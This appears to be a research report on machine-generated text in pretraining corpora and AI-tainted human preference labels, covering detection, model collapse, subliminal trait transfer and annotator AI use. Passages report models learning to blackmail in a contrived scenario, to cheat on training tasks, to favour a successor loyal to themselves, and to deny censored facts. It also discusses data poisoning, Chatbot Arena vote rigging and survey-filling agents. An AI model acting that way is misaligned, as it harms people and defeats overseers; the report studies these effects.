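For recent text, developers can choose sources they trust. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) collects openly licensed text from 30 sources. It does so to avoid copyright problems, but a list of sources also lets developers investigate each one's writing practices. Knowing who published a text doesn't establish who wrote it, though. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025, which found signs of AI use in about 9%, mostly at small local papers.

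Government sites look like a safer source of human text. Pew Research Center's detector flagged between 0.8% and 1.7% of .gov pages in each half-year from 2024 to early 2026, with no upward trend, though each figure is based on only a few hundred pages. But a corpus built mainly from institutional websites would leave out most of the ways people write to each other.

### Watermarks, credentials and labelling laws

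A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each position, and the model is slightly more likely to choose green ones. If half the vocabulary is green, a human text of 200 tokens will contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A watermarked text might contain 140, a count that roughly one human text in 100 million would reach by chance.

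Unlike a label in a page's code, a watermark survives text extraction, but editing weakens it. Edits might reduce a text's green tokens from 140 to 120, a count that about one human text in 350 would reach or exceed. A corpus builder who used 120 as the cutoff on 1.6 billion human pages would wrongly flag over four million of them. Sadasivan and colleagues, who derived the limit on detectors, also showed that paraphrasing can remove a watermark and that an attacker can forge one in human text.

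A strong watermark is good evidence that a particular model produced a text, but its absence proves little. Many models have no watermark, and anyone who runs an open model can switch the watermark off. Checking for a watermark also requires the key or access to the provider's checking tool, so a corpus builder would have to make separate arrangements with every company that uses one.

Content credentials are signed records attached to a file. They can show who signed the file, what tools the signer says were used, and whether anyone has changed it since. They are more practical for photographs and videos than for web text, because the record is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a new page or extracts plain text for a corpus. A valid signature also doesn't prove human authorship, since a person can sign an article that a chatbot wrote.

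China has required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. Providers must put a visible label on certain kinds of content, including text, and a hidden label in the metadata of generated files. They may supply content without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it. A corpus builder would have to look for the hidden label before extracting the text, and text pasted into a web form may never have had one.

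The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark generated text in a form that software can read, unless their tool only assists with standard editing. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties, and EU lawmakers agreed to give systems already on the market a few more months to add the marks. Most of the machine text in existing crawls is therefore too old to have been labelled under these rules.

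Neither law makes it safe for a corpus builder to assume that unlabelled text was written by humans. Some publishers will ignore the rules, others are exempt or outside the laws' jurisdiction, and older text has no label. Labels could still help with measurement by providing a large set of real web pages known to contain machine text, which detector surveys currently lack. Researchers could use those pages to estimate a detector's sensitivity, as long as they allowed for the possibility that people who label their machine text may use different models, or edit it less, than people who don't.

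## What machine text in pretraining does to a model

Machine text in pretraining data can reduce the variety of what a model writes, pass on a trait of the model that generated the text, teach the new model how AI systems are expected to behave, or teach it how a chatbot talks. These effects depend on different amounts and kinds of text. The share of machine text that surveys measure is therefore a fair guide to the loss of variety, but a poor one to the other effects.

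### Loss of variety over repeated training

If a developer trains a model on human text, then trains each new model on the previous one's output, the models' text loses rare things first and eventually bears little resemblance to the original data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

The simplest example uses a bell curve instead of a language model. Each round draws *n* numbers from the current curve, which has mean μ and variance σ², and fits a new curve to them. If *x̄* is the average of the draws, then

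Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² = Σ(*x*ᵢ − μ)² − *n*(*x̄* − μ)²

The first term on the right has an expected value of *n*σ². The second has an expected value of σ², because the average of *n* draws has a variance of σ²/*n*. Dividing by *n* gives the expected variance of the new curve:

(*n*σ² − σ²)/*n* = (1 − 1/*n*)σ²

With *n* draws a round, the expected variance after *t* rounds is (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* of the original. If *n* is 100, about 37% is left after 100 rounds (0.99^100). If *n* is a million, 100 rounds would remove only 0.01%, so the loss depends on the number of rounds relative to the sample size.

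Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias, so the expected variance stays the same from round to round. Shumailov and colleagues' theorem uses this corrected version and still shows that the variance goes to zero with probability 1. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) also proves that the variance collapses in this kind of process. The variance can collapse while its expected value stays constant because each round multiplies it by a random factor. Factors of 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1, but applying both leaves only 75% of the variance. With 100 draws a round, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds, while the mean across runs is unchanged because the variance grows a lot in a few of them.

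In text, the edges of the curve are whatever is rare. If one page in 1,000 expresses an opinion, a model trained on 1,000 random pages has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Later models then have nothing to learn it from. This matters for alignment because a developer who treats the corpus as evidence of what people think would lose the views of small groups first.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect of machine text on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28, so the later models were as uncertain as if choosing among 28 equally likely tokens instead of 20. When each round kept a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor. The models wrote their text with beam search,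 which looks for the most probable continuation and probably narrowed the output faster than ordinary sampling would have.

### When the old data stays

New web pages mostly add to the old ones instead of replacing them. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared adding data with replacing it, using language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters and a dataset of simple children's stories. When each new model trained only on the previous model's stories, the error on held-out stories rose from round to round. When the generated stories were added to all the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell. The extra data alone doesn't explain this, because models trained on an equally large but wholly synthetic dataset still got worse, though more slowly.

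The same researchers proved a similar result for linear regression. Say that fitting a model to one round's data adds an error of *c*. If each round replaces the data, the error after *n* rounds is *cn*. If the data accumulate, the new data in round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total, so their noise moves the fit by 1/*i* as much and adds *c*/*i*² to the squared error. The total can never exceed

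*c*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = *c*π²/6 ≈ 1.64*c*

After ten rounds, the error is 10*c* if each round's data replaces the previous data, and at most about 1.55*c* if the data accumulates. If the dataset grows each round but is wholly synthetic, round *i* adds an error of *c*/*i*, so the total is about 2.9*c* after ten rounds and keeps growing without limit.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) objects that accumulating synthetic data leaves a worse model than training on real data alone, and *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that accumulation cannot improve performance over the rounds. Both claims are consistent with the proof, because a bounded error of 1.64*c* is still larger than *c*. Much of the dispute is about whether "collapse" means any lasting damage or only damage that grows without limit. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own tests on images of faces, the error kept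 rising slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Developers also train on only part of what has accumulated online. According to *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), training each generation on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data produces a slow decline. That seems the closest of these set-ups to real practice, although developers can also sample more heavily from old crawls.

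A small calculation shows why the overall share matters here. Suppose people express some minority view at a rate *h*, and a model expresses it half as often as its training data does. If a fraction *m* of each new corpus comes from the previous model and the rest from people, the rate in the corpus settles at

*h*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *m*/2)

When 25% of the text is machine generated, the view is 86% as common as among people. At 50% it is 67% as common, and at 90% it is 18% as common. Fresh human text keeps the view from disappearing, but the view becomes rarer as the share of machine text grows.

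### Realistic mixtures

The largest experiment with mixed data is by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of Common Crawl text and synthetic text. The synthetic text included web pages that a model had rephrased and textbook chapters that a model had written from scratch on subjects taken from the crawl.

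At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds crawl text reached the same loss (average prediction error) 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on crawl text alone. The best share of rephrased text was usually about 30%. Textbook-style text did worse. Training on it alone gave a notably higher loss, and a mixture with two-thirds textbook-style text was worse than crawl text alone. With one-third textbook-style text, models overtook those trained on crawl text alone after about 20 billion tokens.

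These results count against an earlier claim, which Kang and colleagues discuss, that collapse can occur when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic. That claim came from theory and from a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) also finds that modest shares of synthetic text are safe. It covers models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters and mixtures of up to 50% synthetic text, and reports that the tolerable share rises with the logarithm of model size and varies considerably between tasks.

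Kang and colleagues' results offer little reassurance about the 2026 crawl, even though their best share is close to the previous section's estimate that machine-generated pages contain about 28% of its words. Rephrased pages keep the information from the original page, whereas a content farm's article may have started from a search keyword, which makes it more like the textbooks. The comparison was also with unfiltered crawl text, so some of the benefit may come from the rephrasing model having tidied up messy pages. And the experiment covers a single round of training, while collapse concerns many rounds.

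Loss is also a poor measure of variety. Suppose one page in 10,000 expresses a minority view, and the model's log-perplexity on those pages rises from 2.5 to 3.5. The average over all pages rises by only 0.0001, which nobody would notice. A developer worried about lost viewpoints would have to test for them directly, for example by sampling many answers to a contested question and comparing their variety with that of human answers.

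Most experiments on collapse follow one model and its descendants, but the web contains the output of many models. Dolezal's team, who found that AI pages are more alike in meaning than other pages, consider it an open question whether the damage persists when the models differ. *A Dominant Supplier* reviews research pointing to two opposing effects. Models that train on each other's output become more alike, but dividing a fixed corpus among more models slows the collapse. A web where a few companies' models write most of the machine text would therefore be a worse source of training data than one with the same amount of machine text from many companies' models.

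### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can also pick up a preference from text that has no apparent connection with it, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student, which started from the same base model as the teacher, often came to favour owls too.

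The original explanation depends on the shared starting point, and a simplified version is short. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small change Δ, which contains the love of owls. On any set of prompts, the two models' outputs then differ by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how the outputs respond to each parameter. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and Δ is

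η Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η‖*J*Δ‖²

which is never negative. Learning to continue number lists as the teacher does therefore also moves the student towards the teacher's other parameters. If the student starts somewhere else, the difference between the models is no longer a small change, and the argument doesn't apply.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, objected that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose "rank" limits how many directions it can change the model in. They found that the transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on context. A student trained at rank 32 on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers named wolves in 50% of answers when given the same default instructions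 as in training, but in only 13% when given none, compared with 9% before training.

Feng and colleagues reran the comparison with a separate learning rate for each rank, and the pattern changed. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 LoRA add-on named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, so the transfer isn't an artifact of LoRA, though Nief and colleagues' finding about context still stands. Repeating examples was less effective than adding new ones. At the higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800.

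### How far the shared base is necessary

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition that teacher and student share a base model, using two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They trained student models on lists of numbers generated by a teacher biased toward a favourite animal, then measured how likely each student was to name that animal. Control students were trained on lists from an unbiased model.

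| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

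In every row, far more students were above every control than chance would produce, so transfer does not strictly require a shared base, though having one makes a large difference. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also often came after long training that had damaged the student's general command of language.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers one explanation for the difference. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity, and the model shows a trait when researchers push its activity in that direction. The paper argues that the student learns an approximation of the teacher's steering vector because that vector helps predict the teacher's text. Vectors from one model improved predictions of that model's text but helped much less reliably with another model's text, which fits the weak transfer in the table.

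Tang and colleagues also found that, at least in small models, part of the hidden signal is simply how often the teacher used each number. They made artificial lists that matched only those frequencies, drawing every number independently. In Pythia, these lists kept 40 to 92% of the transfer within a model, and in OLMo they kept 5 to 36%.

### Traits in ordinary prose

Prose can carry a trait from one model to another in more ways than lists of numbers can, and the transfer depends much less on the two models sharing a base. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) used a Qwen model that gave false answers to about 44% of questions on topics the Chinese government censors. Conmy trained a Llama base model, from a different company, on the Qwen model's answers to 20,000 general prompts, after removing the only four answers that a classifier found to touch on sensitive Chinese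 topics. The Llama model still went from denying about 1% of the documented facts in the test to about 35%.

Adding 660 prompts about China changed the result sharply. The student denied 48% of the facts with Qwen's answers to those prompts and about 5% with an honest model's answers.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes similar transfer from a Gemini model to an earlier Gemini base model with different initial weights. One trait that transferred was a tendency to blackmail someone in a contrived office scenario. The researchers used 10,000 prompts and compared Gemini's answers with those of other models. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 of the prompts, all ones where one of the models had refused a request, increased blackmail.

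In both studies, deleting suspicious examples did little. Conmy trained a student model on another model's answers, which raised the student's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Dropping the 4% of prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26%, but keeping those prompts and replacing their answers with ones from a better-behaved model cut it to 9%. Presumably the answers left after deletion carried milder signs of the same disposition, and nothing in the data contradicted them. A corpus filter that removes only the worst documents may fail for the same reason.

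The students in these experiments were existing models, usually trained on thousands of texts by one teacher, rather than new models pretrained on a web crawl. A new pretraining run normally starts from random parameters, so the model shares no base with the models that wrote text on the web. The strong form of subliminal learning should therefore be rare, except when a developer continues to train an old base model whose descendants wrote some of the new data. Tang and colleagues found that the smallest Pythia models picked up a preference from numbers poorly until late in pretraining, so the same text might have less effect early in pretraining.

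The web's mix of authors should also dilute one model's peculiarities, such as a hidden preference for owls. It won't dilute a trait that most chatbots share, such as a relentlessly cheerful tone, because text from all of those chatbots reinforces it. A pretrained model therefore seems more likely to pick up shared traits than one model's peculiarities.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining corpora contain novels about murderous computers, news stories about chatbots and research papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers. People wrote much of this text, some of it decades before ChatGPT. If most of the text about AI in a model's training data describes dangerous systems, the model may behave like them when it acts as an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

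In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on the ordinary data. Another trained on the same data without documents that mentioned AI or sinister non-human minds, which were about 9% of the main corpus. Two more trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make its successor loyal to itself. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

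| Pretraining data | Questions drawn from articles | Questions drawn from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

For each question in the first column, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations, so those results partly measure how well the models absorbed material close to the test. The second column is better evidence because its questions had no matching documents. On those questions, the good examples still had a large effect and the bad ones had none.

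The differences survived a basic version of the training that normally follows pretraining. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. The model pretrained on extra examples of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it. If so, removing every frightening story about AI from the pretraining data could be counterproductive.

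The late stages of pretraining seem to matter most. A model given 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1% of base training made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training. The rate was 13.2% when about eleven times as many tokens were spread throughout base training.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related effect that Anthropic researchers found. A model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also misbehaved in other ways. This wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers first trained the model on documents that broke the association between such cheating and being a bad AI. The documents a model is trained on can therefore change how later training affects its behaviour.

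Tice and colleagues' test has clear limits. Picking one of two written options is very different from acting over many hours with real tools, and the models were small by current standards. The researchers could afford only one pretraining run per condition, and their later training did not include the reinforcement learning that leading developers use. The good examples also failed to prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrow harmful data. Still, a drop from 40% to 6% on unmatched questions is too large to be explained by the wording of the prompts, which the researchers varied.

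To measure this risk, a developer needs to search the corpus for documents about AI and check how the AI systems in them behave. A detector of machine-generated text would miss a human-written novel about a treacherous computer. It would also flag Tice and colleagues' examples of well-behaved AI, which were written by language models but made the model trained on them better aligned.

### Habits and identities of other assistants

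Some pages contain a chatbot's side of a conversation, pasted in by a user or left in by a careless publisher. A model trained on these pages can learn how AI assistants typically talk and who they say made them. *Just Ask* (2026) questioned 41 models and found that 11 of them at some point claimed to come from another developer, most often OpenAI. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists earlier cases, such as Google's Gemini-Pro claiming in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin.

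A model that gives a false identity may have learned it somewhere other than the web. Developers often fine-tune on another model's answers, and *Just Ask* attributes the false identities to fine-tuning data. Even a base model may have seen such answers. Conmy noticed that one of Qwen's base models was much more likely than others to identify itself as Qwen and already repeated some Chinese censorship. He suspects that the developer added assistant-style text late in pretraining.

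The identity a model learns can also be separate from its other habits. Conmy trained a Qwen base model on answers from Google's Gemma, which tends to express distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong. The Qwen model learned to do the same. When he removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names, the model stopped identifying as Gemma but expressed just as much distress. A word filter may therefore correct a false name without changing the behaviour learned from the same answers.

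A model's answer to a question such as "Who made you?" depends mostly on the pages that show a chatbot answering it, and hardly at all on the total amount of machine text. In a corpus of a billion pages, 10,000 might show a chatbot answering that question, with ChatGPT giving 9,000 of the answers. Those 9,000 pages would be 0.0009% of the corpus but 90% of its examples of how to answer. Adding a million machine-written recipes would not change those examples and probably would not change the model's answer.

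The same reasoning applies to refusals, which appear mainly where someone has asked a chatbot for something. But stock phrasing turns up in machine-written articles on every subject, so its frequency should follow the overall share of machine text more closely. A base model also learns from context, though, and can write like a chatbot or a teenager depending on the opening sentence.

The evidence on flattery is the thinnest. The greater positivity of AI pages that Dolezal and colleagues measured could make a model more upbeat, but an upbeat tone, such as praise for a holiday resort, is different from agreeing with a user who is wrong. Later training on people's preferences can also teach a model to flatter. Separating the two causes would require base models that differ only in how much machine text they were trained on, and then giving them the same later training.

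### Share or count as the measure of dose

A sensible measure of a model's exposure to loss of variety combines the machine-generated share of its training tokens with the number of model generations that contributed text and the amount of older text the developer keeps. For the other effects, exposure can be high even when the machine-generated share is low.

In data poisoning experiments, researchers plant documents in the training data to produce a behaviour of their choice. The number of documents they need can stay roughly constant as the model and its corpus grow. A thousand planted documents are 0.001% of 100 million pages and 0.0001% of a billion. If the effect is the same in both cases, it can be predicted from the number of planted documents but not from their share of the corpus.

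That finding may not carry over fully to ordinary web text. Poisoned documents typically tie the behaviour to a rare trigger phrase, so nothing else in the corpus contradicts them. A document about how AI assistants behave is one of many on the subject, and the others may contradict it. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed amount of text is enough to shift a model's alignment. Conmy's 660 prompts were only 3% of the mixture, but they could push the student's behaviour in either direction, depending on the source of the answers. For effects like that, the best measure is probably the share within the relevant context, such as the proportion of the corpus's answers about Tiananmen that are false.

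For subliminal learning, a developer should count the distinct texts from a single model closely related to the one being trained, since Feng and colleagues found that repeats added little. Timing also matters for text about AI, so the developer should separately record how much of it appears in the last stage of pretraining.

General surveys of the web don't help find such small sets. If 1,000 documents out of a billion matter, a random sample of five million pages, about the size of Visokay and colleagues' sample, would contain around five of them. A developer would have to search the whole corpus for specific content, such as first-person statements by an AI or conversations that include a refusal.

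Once the documents are found, the most direct way to test what they do to a model is to train two small models on corpora that differ only in those documents. Deletion achieved little in the fine-tuning studies, so in one corpus the documents should be replaced with text on the same subjects, written by people or by a different model, rather than just removed.

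## Checking whether human preference data is human

Developers also need to know whether people made the choices in their preference data, but they can't infer this from surveys of the web. A preference label is usually a click, which contains no text for a detector to analyse, and annotators have different incentives from people who publish web pages. AI use also varies widely between groups of workers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found signs of it among 8% of survey respondents on one online labour platform and 84% on another.

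### How machine judgments get into the data

Annotators who copy a chatbot's verdict produce labels that look like any others. Copying is tempting because chatbots label text so cheaply. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, calculated that ChatGPT could label a text for less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. MTurk and Prolific, a rival that caters to academic researchers, both forbid workers to use AI, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*.

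Some projects also ask annotators to explain a choice or write a better answer, and annotators can paste that text from a chatbot. Such comments are often too short for a detector to judge reliably. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers, 38 of them to train models. Forty-four had noticed AI-written responses. Most of the 44 excluded the ones they caught, but six said they had kept such responses without treating them differently.

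Sometimes the AI is part of the labelling process. Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, describe how Meta built AI models into its annotation system. A developer can also add machine judgments after people have finished labelling. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) tests cleaning methods that remove or flip labels based on GPT-4o's judgment of each comparison. Removing labels can shift the data toward the judge's preferences, even though people made every label that remains. Suppose people chose answer A in 450 of 1,000 comparisons and the judge, independently of them, chooses A 80% of the time. If the developer keeps only the labels that match the judge's, 360 A labels and 110 B labels remain, and A's share rises from 45% to 77%.

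Automated accounts can vote on public comparison sites. On Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and anyone can download past votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks on about 1.7 million of these votes and found that a few hundred new votes could raise a model's rank. The simulation isn't evidence that anyone has done this. A few hundred votes would also barely change a reward model trained on the full set, because it depends on the overall pattern of choices.

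Other datasets take preferences from forums by treating the reply with more votes as the better one. Automated voters spoil these comparisons, though machine-written replies don't. If one reply has 12 votes and another has 9, four automated votes for the second reply would reverse the label. Someone who collects the votes years later can't check how the voters behaved. Using only votes cast before ChatGPT's release would exclude chatbot-driven accounts but not older vote-buying schemes, and the preferences would be several years old.

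### AI use among paid workers

The first good estimate dates from June 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 MTurk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on human summaries from an earlier study and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. The classifier flagged 33 to 46% of the 46 new summaries as machine-generated, depending on the cutoff. A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the task to 168 workers on Prolific and estimated that about a third had used a language model.

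Studies from 2025 found lower rates on Prolific. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* covers three studies with 928 participants, run between May and July. The researchers flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, then compared the keystrokes with the answers by hand. About 9% of participants had submitted text they apparently hadn't typed, despite measures to deter them.

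Xu and Malkin surveyed people about drones and privacy that July and August. They flagged anyone who copied a question and pasted in a long outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. They flagged four of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on MTurk. With so few people, the true rate on Prolific could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, rather than the 8% observed.

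The fall from a third to under a tenth doesn't show that Prolific's workers became more honest, because people are more likely to use AI to summarise an abstract than to give an opinion, and classifiers and typing logs detect different cases. Other measures give higher figures even for surveys. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) mentions a pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though people do that for many reasons. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on a crowdsourcing platform reported using language models to answer open questions.

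None of these studies observed people comparing chatbot answers, and people may use chatbots differently when a task involves clicking instead of writing. Among the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI, only 67% correctly answered an easy multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, so the suspected AI users had probably used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. Preference annotators who did the same would add random labels, which are less harmful than a chatbot's judgments.

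### Respondents with no person behind them

An AI agent can operate a browser and fill in a whole survey by itself. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of data-quality checks in 6,000 trials. The model doesn't need to be powerful. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single ordinary machine. All three passed the attention checks on a test survey in every run, helped by page code that listed each question's options and input type.

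Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that, besides passing a survey's checks, an agent would have to build a credible account and maintain it under the platform's monitoring, which Westwood didn't test. One of the reply's writers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Two groups have tried to count agents in practice, with very different results. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. An automated check flagged 11 to 16% of those from MTurk and at most 1% of those from any other platform. The flagged responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and built the check, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test it.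 In a trial, the check caught all 125 surveys that agents had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had. Its false positive rate could still be as high as 2.4%, so the figures of 1% or less are compatible with there being no agents on those platforms.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports more alarming results. Across seven platforms, the share of participants who failed its tests for AI ranged from 6% to 41%, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests catch every agent, the Rogan-Gladen formula corrects that range to between 3.7% and 39.5%. But this assumes that people working at home fail the tests no more often than people in a supervised room, which is doubtful. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman says that many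 apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and answered surveys for money. Such people might well fail a test designed to catch AI.

### What a reward model learns from mixed labels

Suppose 45% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a chatbot picks A 80% of the time, and 30% of the labels come from the chatbot. The share of labels for A is then

0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 80% = 31.5% + 24% = 55.5%

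The majority now favors A, as it would whenever the chatbot supplied more than a seventh of the labels. If the same 30% of labels had come from people clicking at random, A's share would be 46.5% and B would still win. Collecting more labels, say 10,000, would only make the developer more certain of the wrong figure.

A reward model turns these shares into scores. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer A depends on the difference between the two answers' scores, *r*:

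P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Solving for the difference gives log(P / (1 − P)). A scores 0.20 below B with purely human labels and 0.22 above B with the mixed labels.

Tuning the language model magnifies this small gap. Developers usually reward the model for high-scoring answers and penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. The best trade-off multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If β = 0.1 and the model originally gives each answer half the time, then after tuning it gives A about 12% of the time if the labels are human and 90% if they are mixed.

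A real reward model also generalises, so if the chatbot tends to pick longer answers, the reward model will score longer answers more highly everywhere, including on questions that only people labelled. It normally has no information about who made each label, so it can't learn to discount the chatbot's labels.

The example is a harsh one, because chatbots often make the same choices as people. In *TaP* (2025), people and models compared pairs of answers to 300 prompts. People agreed with the models close to 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. Copying a chatbot's choice therefore does harm mainly on questions where people and chatbots differ, which are the questions for which a developer most needs human labels.

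### Why agreement can rise as the data get worse

Developers often judge labels by how often annotators agree. But annotators who copy the same chatbot will agree with each other almost every time. Suppose two people agree on 65% of comparisons, a person and the chatbot agree on 60%, and two annotators who both copy the chatbot agree on 95%. If a share *q* of labels is copied, the expected agreement between two labels is

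(1 − *q*)² × 65% + 2*q*(1 − *q*) × 60% + *q*² × 95%

| Share of labels copied | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 65% | 64% | 66% | 70% | 78% |

At 30%, which is enough to flip the majority in the earlier example, agreement has hardly changed. At 70%, agreement has risen enough that the developer might think the annotators had become more careful.

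An experiment with real annotators shows the same tendency. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label themes in recorded community conversations, with five people reading each excerpt. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. All five annotators applied 38% of the suggested labels when these were already highlighted on the screen, compared with 8% when annotators hadn't seen the suggestions.

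The suggestions also changed the findings. In one set of 200 excerpts about COVID-19, unaided annotators found four in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who saw suggestions found 19. Reviewing the suggestions was part of the job, so these annotators weren't cheating, and they adopted suggestions at similar rates when told that they came from AI. The suggestions didn't make them any faster. Using labels made this way as an answer key would also inflate GPT-4's test scores.

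### Openly declared AI feedback

Many developers have a model choose between answers on purpose. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure in which one model writes pairs of answers and a model, given a second prompt, picks the better answer in each pair. The second prompt can include instructions such as favouring courteous, clear and concise replies. This costs less than hiring people and gives more consistent labels.

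It can also give better ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports two agreement rates for each way of labelling. They were 75% and 63% for models alone, 81% and 76% for people without AI tools, and 87% and 77% for people and models together. The combination helped most on factual questions, where a model with search tools can check an answer. (Agreement is an imperfect measure here too, for the reason just given.)

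When AI feedback is declared, the developer can record which model made each label and what instructions it followed, as with synthetic text in pretraining. If the model is found to favour long answers, the developer can change the instructions and relabel everything, or have people relabel a sample to see how much their labels differ from the model's. If the contamination is hidden, the developer doesn't know which labels to redo. Declared feedback can also become hidden if someone merges several datasets and drops the column that records who made each label.

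### Whether later training is spared

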